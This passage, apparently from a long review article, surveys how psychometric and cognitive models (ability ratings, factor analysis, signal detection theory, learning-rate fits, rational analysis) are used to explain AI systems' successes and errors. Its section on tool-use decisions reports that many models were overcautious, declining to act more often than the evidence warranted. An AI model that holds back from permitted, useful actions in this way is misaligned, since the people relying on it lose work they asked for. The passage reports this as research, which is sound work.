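| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| A single rating of the question's difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The figures for the two text-based predictors come from the 2025 preprint, whose results for the 19 ratings differ from the published ones by at most 0.001.

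On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model predicted success as well as the ratings did, but it took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the random forest. The ratings were better on unfamiliar material. The word-based predictor did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned associations between topics and success that did not hold elsewhere. The random forest's probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about one percentage point on familiar tasks, 2.4 on new tasks and 3.8 on new benchmarks.

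An AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one success and one failure, the predictor gives the success the higher score about three times in four. That would help a company choose which of several models should handle a batch of questions, but it is weak grounds for trusting any one answer.

GPT-4o produced the single difficulty rating by judging how hard each question was on a scale of 1 to 5. The 19 ratings beat that rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Much of the predictive power that carries over to a new benchmark therefore comes from a general estimate of how hard each question is.

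Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the research, reports about 88% accuracy from comparing a model's profile with a task's demands. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 that a random forest achieved for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. AUROC is not the share of correct predictions, and the random forest learns directly from the ratings instead of using the profile. The formula that uses the profile had an average AUROC of 0.757, even though its abilities came from the same battery. A profile therefore predicts success, but much less well than the random forest.

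*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) also used the ratings, on 16 of the scales, to pick a small, varied set of questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks. The method estimated a model's full score from its answers to 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2%. A comparable method based on item response theory first needs the results of 319 other models. An average score is easier to predict than a single answer because errors on individual questions partly cancel out.

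### What benchmarks really measure

The ratings also show what a benchmark requires before any model takes it. A test of logical reasoning should include both easy and hard logic problems and make few other heavy demands. Many of the 20 benchmarks either covered too narrow a range of difficulty or made heavy demands on other abilities. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale. Three tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can barely separate a good model from a very good one.

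A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability (how uncommon, long and hard to guess a question is) had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, so much of a model's success on these benchmarks can be predicted from these three features. However, the atypicality scores are GPT-4o's estimates, and nobody checked them against the models' training data.

Researchers had disagreed about whether language models can reason, citing high scores on some tests or low scores on others. Zhou and colleagues examined this dispute by rating 12 of the benchmarks cited. Most questions in MATH500, which developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, demand only level 2 or 3, so a high score shows competence at a middling level.

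OlymMATH is a set of competition problems with an easy part, where most reasoning demands are around level 3, and a hard part, where most are at level 4. One DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard part. A model whose ability lies between the two levels should do well on the easy part and badly on the hard part, which could explain the drop. If so, a much weaker or much stronger model should show a smaller drop.

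A harder test can also demand more of abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. RIMO has two versions of its olympiad problems, one asking for a number and the other for a proof. Its designers attributed the lower scores on proofs to poor mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the proofs demand only slightly more reasoning, but noticeably more comprehension, written expression and monitoring of one's own thinking. The two versions are also graded differently.

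### Errors and overlaps in the ratings

This method depends on the ratings, and some are wrong. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the five people rated the demand for knowledge of applied science at 0, while GPT-4o rated it at 4. Shuffling the answer options in 200 questions should not change the ratings. They changed little overall, with an average agreement of 0.92 before and after shuffling, but agreement on everyday knowledge was only 0.74.

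The choice of rater mattered little as long as the rater was good. With DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks. With a much smaller Llama model, it fell to 0.803 and 0.714. Strong language models may still make the same mistakes, and replacing one with another would not reveal them.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings might be distorted on questions that it couldn't answer. Zhou and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.06 between its disagreements with people and its failures, which they took as a sign that the two are mostly unrelated. But the correlations for individual scales ran from −0.35 to 0.38, and positive and negative values cancel in an average. The low average therefore doesn't rule out distortion on scales such as applied science, where the correlation was 0.38.

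The scales also overlap. Most correlations between them were low or moderate, but two exceeded 0.8, both involving the scale for forming concepts. Zhou and colleagues point out that even scales with a correlation of 0.8 can give the same question different levels. Researchers need many such questions to estimate the two abilities separately. Covering every combination of levels on 19 scales would take about 600 trillion questions. Using only questions on which one demand dominates reduces the problem, but Zhou and colleagues accept that the resulting ability estimates still depend on the correlations in the battery. Apparent weaknesses in logic and in forming concepts may therefore be a single weakness.

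### Do human categories suit machines?

Zhou and colleagues adapted their categories from research on human intelligence, including the CHC theory, and from work on animals and AI. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they thought revealed little about a machine. To test their choice, they compared it with other sets of categories. Predictions based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort exercises into six types, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, had an AUROC of 0.659 on familiar tasks and 0.582 on new benchmarks. Some human categories therefore predict machine performance much better than others.

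The longer list has an advantage in that comparison, but length is not the main reason it did better. Zhou and colleagues still reached 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks using only their six most important ratings. If six ratings predict success on new benchmarks about as well as 19, the predictions can't show that all the distinctions between abilities are real. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most important ratings differ between families of models, so a short list that suits one family may fail for another.

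Another approach is to derive the categories from the models' scores using factor analysis, as psychologists did with people. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which Wang and colleagues cited, found three factors in the scores of 29 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one of these factors, comprehension, accounted for a third of the shared variation and had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. That factor alone did not fit the scores well enough, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

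Most later studies also found one dominant factor. It accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and 79% among leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported the highest figure, 90%, but used only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though that result may be based on as few as five models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) is an exception. It found several finer skills, such as understanding long documents, that behave differently from general language understanding.

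A dominant factor doesn't show that models have only one ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill increase together because all three tend to increase with age. Newer and larger language models likewise tend to be better at almost everything. Factor analysis finds what varies together in a particular group of models, so the result can change with a different group.

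Zhou and colleagues argue for fixing the categories of ability in advance. They think the two 2023 studies most likely reached different conclusions because their samples of models differed. Estimates from item response theory also depend on which models are sampled. A model's ability score under Zhou and colleagues' rubrics doesn't depend on other models, and each ability is defined from the start, whereas researchers have to interpret a factor after finding it. They add that the factor studies can't predict results on new tasks, beyond a rough guess about which abilities would help.

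The drawback of fixed categories is that the results can't show that they are wrong. A factor analysis can find one factor where researchers expected five, but the rubrics produce 18 numbers for any system, whether or not it has 18 separable abilities. The predictions support the view that these human categories describe what makes a question hard for a machine. They don't support the stronger claim that a machine's abilities divide along the same lines, because they would be just as good if that claim were false.

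### Tendencies, where more is not always better

An ability profile also omits what a system tends to do. A model may be able to answer a question correctly but refuse, or be unable to and answer anyway. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call these tendencies propensities and extend ADeLe's method to them.

More ability never lowers the chance of success in the usual formulas, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is the best choice. A very cautious model would take the $10, and a reckless one would try for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band of suitable values instead of a single difficulty:

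P(success) = *A* × logistic(*a*(θ − *l*)) × logistic(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and *a* is the steepness, which is greater when the band is narrow. One logistic term rises as the tendency passes the lower limit, and the other falls as it passes the upper limit, so the curve is a hill. The factor *A* sets the curve's peak to 100%. For the gambling question, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of caution. With the basic steepness set to 1, the chance of success is 100% at −1, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary one from item response theory.

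The width of the band depends on how much is at stake. If a model biased towards red has to choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue one containing $101, even a slight bias would make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot contains $200, the model can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to make claims about things one doesn't know. For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that failures would reflect the tendency and not a lack of ability. A language model rated each question's band. They tested 12 models, both without special instructions and with instructions that pushed the tendency to one of seven levels, from −3 to 3.

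In most cases, the measured tendency followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Exceptions included GPT-4o, which followed instructions about extraversion less consistently (0.60). Without instructions, Llama 3.2 had a strong tendency to take risks (−2.79). A short instruction can change most models' tendencies a lot, so each measurement applies to a model under particular instructions, and a company that changes its assistant's instructions would have to measure again.

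Ratings for tendencies slightly improved predictions of success. One test used 360 questions with accompanying text. Half could not be answered from the text, so a model had to recognise when it couldn't know. Adding the tendency ratings to ADeLe's 18 ratings raised the average AUROC by up to 0.02. On six ADeLe benchmarks not designed to test tendencies, the added ratings made no significant difference on familiar material. On new benchmarks, they raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

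The predictors in these tests used ratings of the questions and learned each model's weaknesses from its record. The gains are therefore only indirect evidence that a tendency measured in one setting carries over to another. An evaluator would need to know whether it does before giving a risk-seeking model control of a budget. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more, relative to abilities, in social settings and in long tasks where a system acts on its own, but they leave testing this to future work.

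## What is learned by fitting models of human thought to an AI system's behaviour?

An ability profile estimates how much of each ability a system has, while a cognitive model, such as one of the subtraction bugs, proposes the steps that lead to an answer. Cognitive models of choices and judgements are usually equations with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, that might stand for how fast someone learns or how much risk they accept.

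Researchers who fit models of human thought to an AI system's behaviour write down several rival accounts of how the system might choose. They find the parameter values at which each account best matches some of the system's responses, then compare how well the accounts predict the rest. They should also run the whole procedure on simulated data, where they know the right answer, to check that the procedure finds it.

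### Telling ability from bias

One of the simplest cognitive models is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Suppose a person studies a list of words, then sees those words mixed with an equal number of new ones and has to call each word old or new. The theory assumes that old words feel more familiar on average, and that the person says "old" whenever a word's familiarity exceeds some threshold. Its basic form also assumes that familiarity follows a bell curve with the same spread for old and new words.

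Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to say "old". Both come from the hit rate H, the share of old words the person calls old, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of new words the person calls old:

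d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A person with 80% hits and 7% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.48), or 2.32, and a c of 0.32. A person with 80% hits and 33% false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.20. Both recognise the same share of old words, but the second has a worse memory (lower d′) and says "old" more readily (lower c).

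| Person | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 7% | 86.5% | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 80% | 33% | 73.5% | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| C | 55% | 5% | 75% | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| D | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |

C and D have the same accuracy for different reasons. C has the better memory but is too cautious, and could reach about 81% accuracy by moving its threshold to the midpoint. D's threshold is already at the midpoint, so D can improve only by remembering more.

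The same distinction applies to an AI assistant that has to decide when to use a tool. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy on a benchmark of such decisions, at 65% and 64%. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models were about equally good at distinguishing examples that needed the tool from those that did not, so a developer should make Gemma call the tool more readily and Phi less readily.

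To compare thresholds across 44 open models, Dong and colleagues wrote questions with a known amount of evidence. A question might ask whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, or in a dangerously wet one. A rule scores how much closer to normal the tool brings the room, from −3 to 3, and "yes" is correct above zero. They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = logistic(*a*(evidence − τ))

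The slope *a* corresponds to sensitivity, and τ, the evidence at which the curve crosses 50%, to the criterion. Larger models in a family usually had steeper slopes. The data determined the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of these answered "yes" less often than they should have.

However, the fitted curve did not describe the models very well. The models responded to whether the tool would help but not to how much, and a simple step function predicted new answers as well as the curve did. Nine of the 21 models said "yes" less than half the time at every level of evidence, so for them τ marks a crossing that appears in the fitted equation but not in their answers. For some models, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues found this by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "go ahead".

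Signal detection theory can also identify a failure that a bias toward one answer can't explain. In a pilot study for *Represented but misread* (2026), Jochen Laubrock asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Each model recognised at most 16% of the AI messages, although two of the models had written them. A strong tendency to answer "human" could explain the low recognition rate, but it couldn't make a human message seem more AI-like than an AI one, because it applies to all messages equally.

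Laubrock therefore looked at the models' confidence ratings. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so its main problem was its threshold for calling a message AI-written. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 20% to 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its ratings reflected a difference between the two kinds of message, but in the wrong direction.

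The main study used six open base models and their post-trained versions, which allowed Laubrock to look inside the networks. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated human from AI texts well, even where the models' answers did not. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average. But when the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training improved the answers of several base models that had done poorly. The d′ of a model's answers therefore measures how well the model uses information for a particular question, and can be low even when the network contains that information. There were few chat messages, only 61 of them from people, and Laubrock can't share them, but the data on negated statements are public.

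### Fitting a model of learning

Signal detection theory has formulas that convert two percentages directly into two parameters. Most cognitive models have no such formulas, so a computer has to search for the best parameter values. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, carried out all the steps on four language models, including GPT-4, that repeatedly chose between imaginary slot machines.

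During the learning phase, the machines always appeared in the same groups, usually pairs, and the model saw what every machine in the group paid. In the test phase, the model chose between machines in new pairs, without feedback. People who do this task often prefer a low-paying machine that was the better of its pair to a higher-paying machine that was the worse of its pair. They seem to remember both the size of each payout and how it compared with the other machine's.

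Hayes and colleagues wrote this idea as an equation for the subjective value of a payout:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

Suppose payouts have ranged from $12 to $39. On a scale from 0 to 1 across that range, $18 has an absolute value of 0.22 and $21 has 0.33. If the $18 machine is always paired with one that pays $15, its relative value is 1, because it is the better of the two. If the $21 machine is always paired with one that pays $24, its relative value is 0. With a weight ω of 0.26 on relative value, the $18 machine is worth 0.42 and the $21 machine 0.25, so the model predicts that the $18 machine will be wrongly chosen when the two are offered together.

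Two more equations complete the account. After each payout, the expectation for a machine moves part of the way towards the new value:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (value − old expectation)

The learning rate α sets how far the expectation moves. The chance of choosing machine A over machine B is logistic(β × (expectation for A − expectation for B)). When β is large, even small differences decide the choice. Hayes and colleagues also allowed for a preference for whichever machine the prompt listed first.

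The eight rival models covered every combination of three decisions: whether ω is zero or free to vary, whether payouts that support the choice just made have the same learning rate as payouts that count against it, and whether β is the same in both phases. A payout supports the choice if the chosen machine pays more than expected or another machine pays less than expected. Fitting each model meant finding the parameter values that made the language model's actual choices most probable. For example, if a model gives three observed choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, these multiply to 0.43, and other values of α or ω may raise that figure.

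A model with extra parameters can nearly always fit the data more closely, partly by fitting noise. Hayes and colleagues corrected for this with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises each extra parameter. They also used cross-validation, fitting each model to 29 of the 30 runs of the experiment, predicting the choices in the remaining run, and repeating this until every run had been left out once. The two methods gave very similar results, and on four of the five tasks, models with relative value performed best more often than models without it.

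Hayes and colleagues then generated artificial choices from each of the eight models and ran the same comparison on them. The comparison picked the correct model 66% of the time, while random guessing would pick it 12.5% of the time. When it was wrong, it almost always chose a simpler model with the right account of value. The evidence that relative value matters is therefore stronger than the evidence about the number of learning rates.

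Parameters, like models, need to be tested on simulated data. A researcher might simulate a subject with a learning rate of 0.3 and check whether fitting returns a value near 0.3. It may not, because a slow learner who chooses decisively can make much the same choices as a fast learner who chooses erratically. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) reports checks of both models and parameters for a study of people. The comparison identified the model that had generated the data between 68% and 98% of the time, depending on which of the five models it was. The fitted parameters also had low correlations with one another, a sign that one was not making up for errors in another. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) warns that complex models may make the important parameters hard to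 infer.

The estimates showed human-like habits in the four language models. The weight on relative value, ω, averaged 0.11 when the prompt only listed the payouts and 0.26 when it also compared them in words. The comparisons improved the models' choices within the original pairs but worsened them on the new ones. Learning rates were about 0.49 for payouts that supported the model's choice and 0.16 for those that counted against it.

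On one task, where every payout was either 0 or 1, these unequal learning rates could produce the bias without any relative value, because a learner who discounts disappointments from a favourite machine will overrate it. The comparison on that task favoured cognitive models without relative value. All the experiments date from early 2024, and in earlier work, telling an AI model to estimate the payoffs before choosing almost removed the bias. The fitted parameters may therefore be very different for current AI models that reason at length before answering.

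Simulated data can only show whether the method distinguishes the models on the researchers' list. The true process may not be on that list, and several models often fit the data when only choices are recorded. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search for equations that describe how people choose between gambles. Adding what people said while thinking aloud changed the type of model found for 69.4% of the participants and improved predictions of new choices.

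### CogBench and the habits behind a score

Experiments designed to expose habits can be informative even without a full comparison of cognitive models. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran seven psychology experiments on 35 language models and took ten measures of how they made choices. The measures included learning rate, willingness to wait for a larger reward, and the weight given to prior beliefs compared with new evidence. On each measure, 0 stood for random behaviour and 1 for the average person.

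GPT-4 and Claude 1, the best performers, matched people's scores on five of six tasks, but none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the measures. In a task of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, most models scored higher than people but hardly explored the less familiar option, as GPT-3 had done earlier. All seven gave far more weight to prior beliefs than to new evidence.

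An experiment on risk-taking showed most clearly that a score can leave out how a model behaves. The player pumps up an imaginary balloon that earns more with every pump but may burst and lose everything. The models either never took a risk or always risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its post-trained chat version got the same score, although one did the first and the other did the second.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also concluded that training with human feedback makes models more human-like. On a two-dimensional map of the measures, models with this training were about twice as close to people as models without it. On the ten measures themselves, the average distance was only 11.7% smaller, so much of the apparent effect came from the map.

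All these models are now obsolete, but the larger problem of interpreting the measures remains. People who take more risks in the balloon task also report taking more risks in life. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown a similar connection for language models, so a model's "risk-taking" score might describe only its behaviour in the balloon task.

### Guessing what an opponent will do

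A cognitive model can fit behaviour better than its rivals and still describe it badly. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people and language models infer what others believe and intend. In its inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when inspected and shirking when not. Sixty-seven people and several groups of language model runs played 150 rounds as the employee against a program that adapted to their choices.

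| Cognitive model | How the employee decides |
|---|---|
| Fixed chance | Works with the same probability in every round |
| Reinforcement learning | Favours whatever has paid well |
| Fictitious play | Tracks how often the employer inspects, and responds to that |
| Influence play | Also considers how the employer will react to the employee's own choices |

In fictitious play, the employee updates their belief after each round in the same way as the expectation for a slot machine. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 50% chance of no inspection, the employer doesn't inspect, and the learning rate is 0.3. The employee's estimate rises to 65%, which favours shirking. Influence play adds a term, weighted by κ, for how the employee's last choice should have changed the employer's expectations. If κ is zero, influence play reduces to fictitious play.

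Influence play best fitted the choices of both people and GPT-5, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Reinforcement learning best fitted the choices of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek when the prompt only asked for a choice. When Sohail and colleagues asked these two systems to predict the employer's move first, the best fit changed to influence play for GPT-4.1 and fictitious play for DeepSeek, and both earned more.

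Sohail and colleagues then had each winning model play the game on its own, to test whether it behaved like the subjects it had been fitted to. The model fitted to people worked in 35% of rounds, close to the 34% for people themselves. For DeepSeek with the simple prompt, the reinforcement learning model worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 59% and 4.8%. Even for GPT-5, the influence play model reproduced how often it worked but not how often it switched choices.

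This can happen because fitting uses the subject's real history. If a system has shirked 20 times in a row, an equation can predict the next shirk fairly easily. When the equation generates its own history, small errors build up, and here the simulated player drifted towards working. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-Psych-Agent*, describe a similar problem in tests that give a language model a human participant's record and ask for the next response. Each prediction starts from the human's past choices, so the test never shows what happens after the model's own unusual choices. Their alternative is a set of 25 experiments in which an AI system's actions affect what happens next.

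The fitted parameters were also less informative for language models. People with a higher κ changed their choices more often and earned more, as the theory predicts. These relationships were weaker and only partial in the language model groups, because each group consisted of runs of one model with one prompt, and the estimated differences between runs were close to zero. Sohail and colleagues treat the parameters as interpretable only for people, so their 2,099 language model runs can't be treated as 2,099 individuals.

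In a second game, a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication. Its results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's became slightly worse. However, GPT-5's prompt listed the outcomes of previous rounds, whereas people had to remember them.

### Changing one's mind about a defendant

Reasoning about evidence gives a simple example of why rival models need a well-chosen experiment. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt, 0.25, by 4 and gives even odds, or 50%. Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways in which people depart from this. One comes from the economist David Grether:

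odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

When α and β are both 1, the model is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 means the reasoner neglects the starting probability, and a β below 1 means the reasoner underuses the evidence. Another proposal is that people move only part of the way from their old belief to the Bayesian one.

| Rule | Evidence 4 times as likely if guilty | Evidence 100 times as likely if guilty |
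|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 96% |
| Moves halfway to the Bayesian answer | 35% | 58% |
| Underuses evidence (β = 0.5) | 33% | 71% |
| Neglects the starting probability (α = 0.5) | 67% | 98% |

An experiment that used only weak evidence could hardly distinguish a juror who moves halfway from one who underuses evidence, no matter how many trials it ran. With strong evidence, the two differ by 13 percentage points.

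Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, applied rules like these to records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A language model rated the strength of each piece of evidence, and people's ratings largely agreed. Cheng and colleagues then revealed the evidence in stages to six other models, which acted as the court. Where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answers, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated more weakly. A moderate correlation is compatible with most of the rules in the table, because they all move belief in the same direction.

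Cheng and colleagues also gave language models an equation with set parameters and asked them to follow it, the reverse of the usual procedure of estimating parameters from behaviour. Large models could do this approximately, but small ones could not. Training small models to follow the equations reduced their errors by 26.5% on parameter values not covered in training. They wanted to create varied simulated jurors, including biased ones, for training other models to persuade. Small models that practised on these varied jurors changed the simulated court's beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on Bayesian jurors.

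### The problem the model was trained to solve

John Anderson, whose group developed ACT-R, argued in 1990 that we can explain much of human thought by asking what problem the mind adapted to solve, in what environment, and with what limits on computation. This approach, called rational analysis, predicts behaviour from the best solution to that problem. Bayes' rule is the best solution to the juror's problem, but developers trained language models mainly to predict the next token of text. A model's answer can therefore be wrong for the task and still make sense for the training problem.

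*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) analyses language models in terms of the problem they are trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text, and the limits of a neural network. It predicts that a model will do better when the answer is likely text, when the question is likely text, and when the task is common. The first prediction is illustrated by GPT-4, which counted 30 letters more accurately than 29, and 30 is the more likely answer in text.

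Their best-known test used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding it doesn't require guessing what the message probably says.

| Task for GPT-4 | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher (likely or unlikely message) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (likely or unlikely result) | 97% | 53% |
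| Encode a cipher (likely or unlikely original) | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare version) | 42% | 23% |

Bayes' rule helps to explain the pattern. The probability of an answer given the question depends on how well the answer fits the question and on how common the answer is in general. If a system decodes a cipher perfectly, only one sentence fits, and it does not matter how common that sentence is. If the system decodes imperfectly, the correct sentence might fit only ten times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is also 100 times as common, the odds favour it by ten to one. It would then be reasonable for a system trained to predict text to choose the wrong sentence.

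Tests designed for people would probably not have revealed this weakness, because people have no special difficulty with a cipher whose message is unusual. But McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do them. They asked for answers directly, without the step-by-step reasoning that usually improves accuracy.

Later studies tested models that did reason. According to The Decoder's *language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning*, a study of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 found that the likelihood of the answer still affected accuracy when the models decoded ciphers step by step, as did memorised knowledge and the number of steps.

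McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, then tested o1, OpenAI's first model designed to reason at length. It did much better than its predecessors on many tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task rarity mostly disappeared, partly because o1 made too few mistakes for a difference to show. It reappeared when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to put words that all began with the letter *i* into reverse alphabetical order. Even when accuracy was almost the same on the common and rare versions of a task, o1 sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one.

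*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates the influence of prior expectations by asking small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models which shift produced a string of random letters. The string contains no message, so no shift is a better answer than any other, and a consistent preference for one must come from the model.

Rational analysis depends on identifying the right problem, and prediction is no longer the only problem AI systems are trained to solve. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their first analysis because it was a much shorter phase. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete account must include every kind of training a system has had.

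### What a learning rate means in a language model

Rational analysis makes predictions without specifying a mechanism, but a learning rate seems to specify one. The weights of a language model normally stay fixed during an experiment, however. In the slot machine tasks, the prompt contained every earlier payout, and nobody had designed the model to store an expected payout and adjust it by a set fraction after each result.

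A fitted learning rate can be a useful summary of a system's behaviour, even if the system does not perform the model's calculation. In the model, a learning rate of 0.49 means that the latest payout gets 49% of the weight, the one before it 25% and the one before that 13%. A rate of 0.16 spreads the weight much more evenly, at 16%, 13% and 11%. A developer could use the rate to predict how strongly one unusual result will sway the system.

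Parameter names can lead researchers to assume things that are true only of people. Hayes and colleagues found that β, which measures the decisiveness of choices, fell from about 17.9 in the learning phase to 11.1 in the test phase, and suggested that this may be a kind of forgetting. Forgetting is a natural explanation for a person who has to remember dozens of payouts, but a language model has the full list in its context, so it is at least as likely that unfamiliar pairs made its choices less consistent.

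Psychologists can't observe a learning rate or a criterion in people either. They justify the names of these parameters partly by showing that each one responds to the right kind of change in an experiment. For example, paying people more for hits should shift their criterion but not their sensitivity, while blurring the pictures should reduce their sensitivity without shifting their criterion.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tried a similar test on three language models by varying temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The hypothesis was that temperature acts like a change in payment and shifts only the criterion. Across 168,000 answers to factual questions, raising it shifted the criterion but also made the models' confidence a better guide to which answers were right, while accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes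 the answers as well as the confidence in them, whereas changing a human observer's payment doesn't change the pictures they judge. The assumption of equal spread also failed in all 42 conditions. Cacioli therefore treats signal detection theory as a way to break down performance, not as a model of how language models think.

Looking inside the network can show whether a fitted parameter corresponds to anything there. Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma 7B, a base model, on one of their slot machine tasks and recorded the activity of 3,072 units in its final layer. When the prompt compared the payouts in words, the activity of 72% of the units was related to the machines' relative values, compared with 3% for the plain prompt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer produces the model's answers, and those answers followed relative value much more closely when the prompt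 included the comparisons. Activity that only reflected the coming choice would produce a similar pattern.

Ruling that out requires an intervention, and Dong and colleagues carried one out on the criterion. They identified a direction in the models' internal activity and shifted the activity along it, which made the models more likely to act. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been shifted in this way. The criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity, and shifting the activity in a random direction did not have this effect. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious and fell for those that had already acted too readily, as their original criteria predicted.

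## How closely do AI systems' answers and errors match people's?

A fitted equation describes one habit in one task. Researchers can also measure behavioural fit, meaning how well a system's responses match or predict people's, over dozens or hundreds of tasks without modelling the process behind the responses. But a system can resemble people in one respect and not in another. It may get the same average score but fail different questions. It may do worse in the same conditions as people but make several times as many mistakes in them. Or it may always pick the most popular answer, even when a third of people choose something else.

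### From a model's output to a human measure

Experiments on people record key presses, ratings and response times, while language models produce probabilities and text. Comparing the two requires a linking hypothesis, a stated rule that maps a model's outputs to a human measure such as choice or response time. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) describes four linking hypotheses in common use. Its running example is a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. Taylor Webb's group replaced the pictures with digits so that language models could take the test.

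| Linking hypothesis | What researchers take from the model | Human measure | In the matrix test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Distances between items in the network's internal activity | Judgements of likeness or typicality | Does the activity reflect the rule behind the puzzle? |
| Surprisal | How improbable the model finds a word or answer | Reading or response time | Is the right completion less surprising than the wrong ones? |
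| Prompting | The answer to the same instructions people get | The answers people give | Does the model choose the right completion? |
| Process trace | The length or structure of the reasoning it writes first | Response time or effort | Does the model write more on harder puzzles? |

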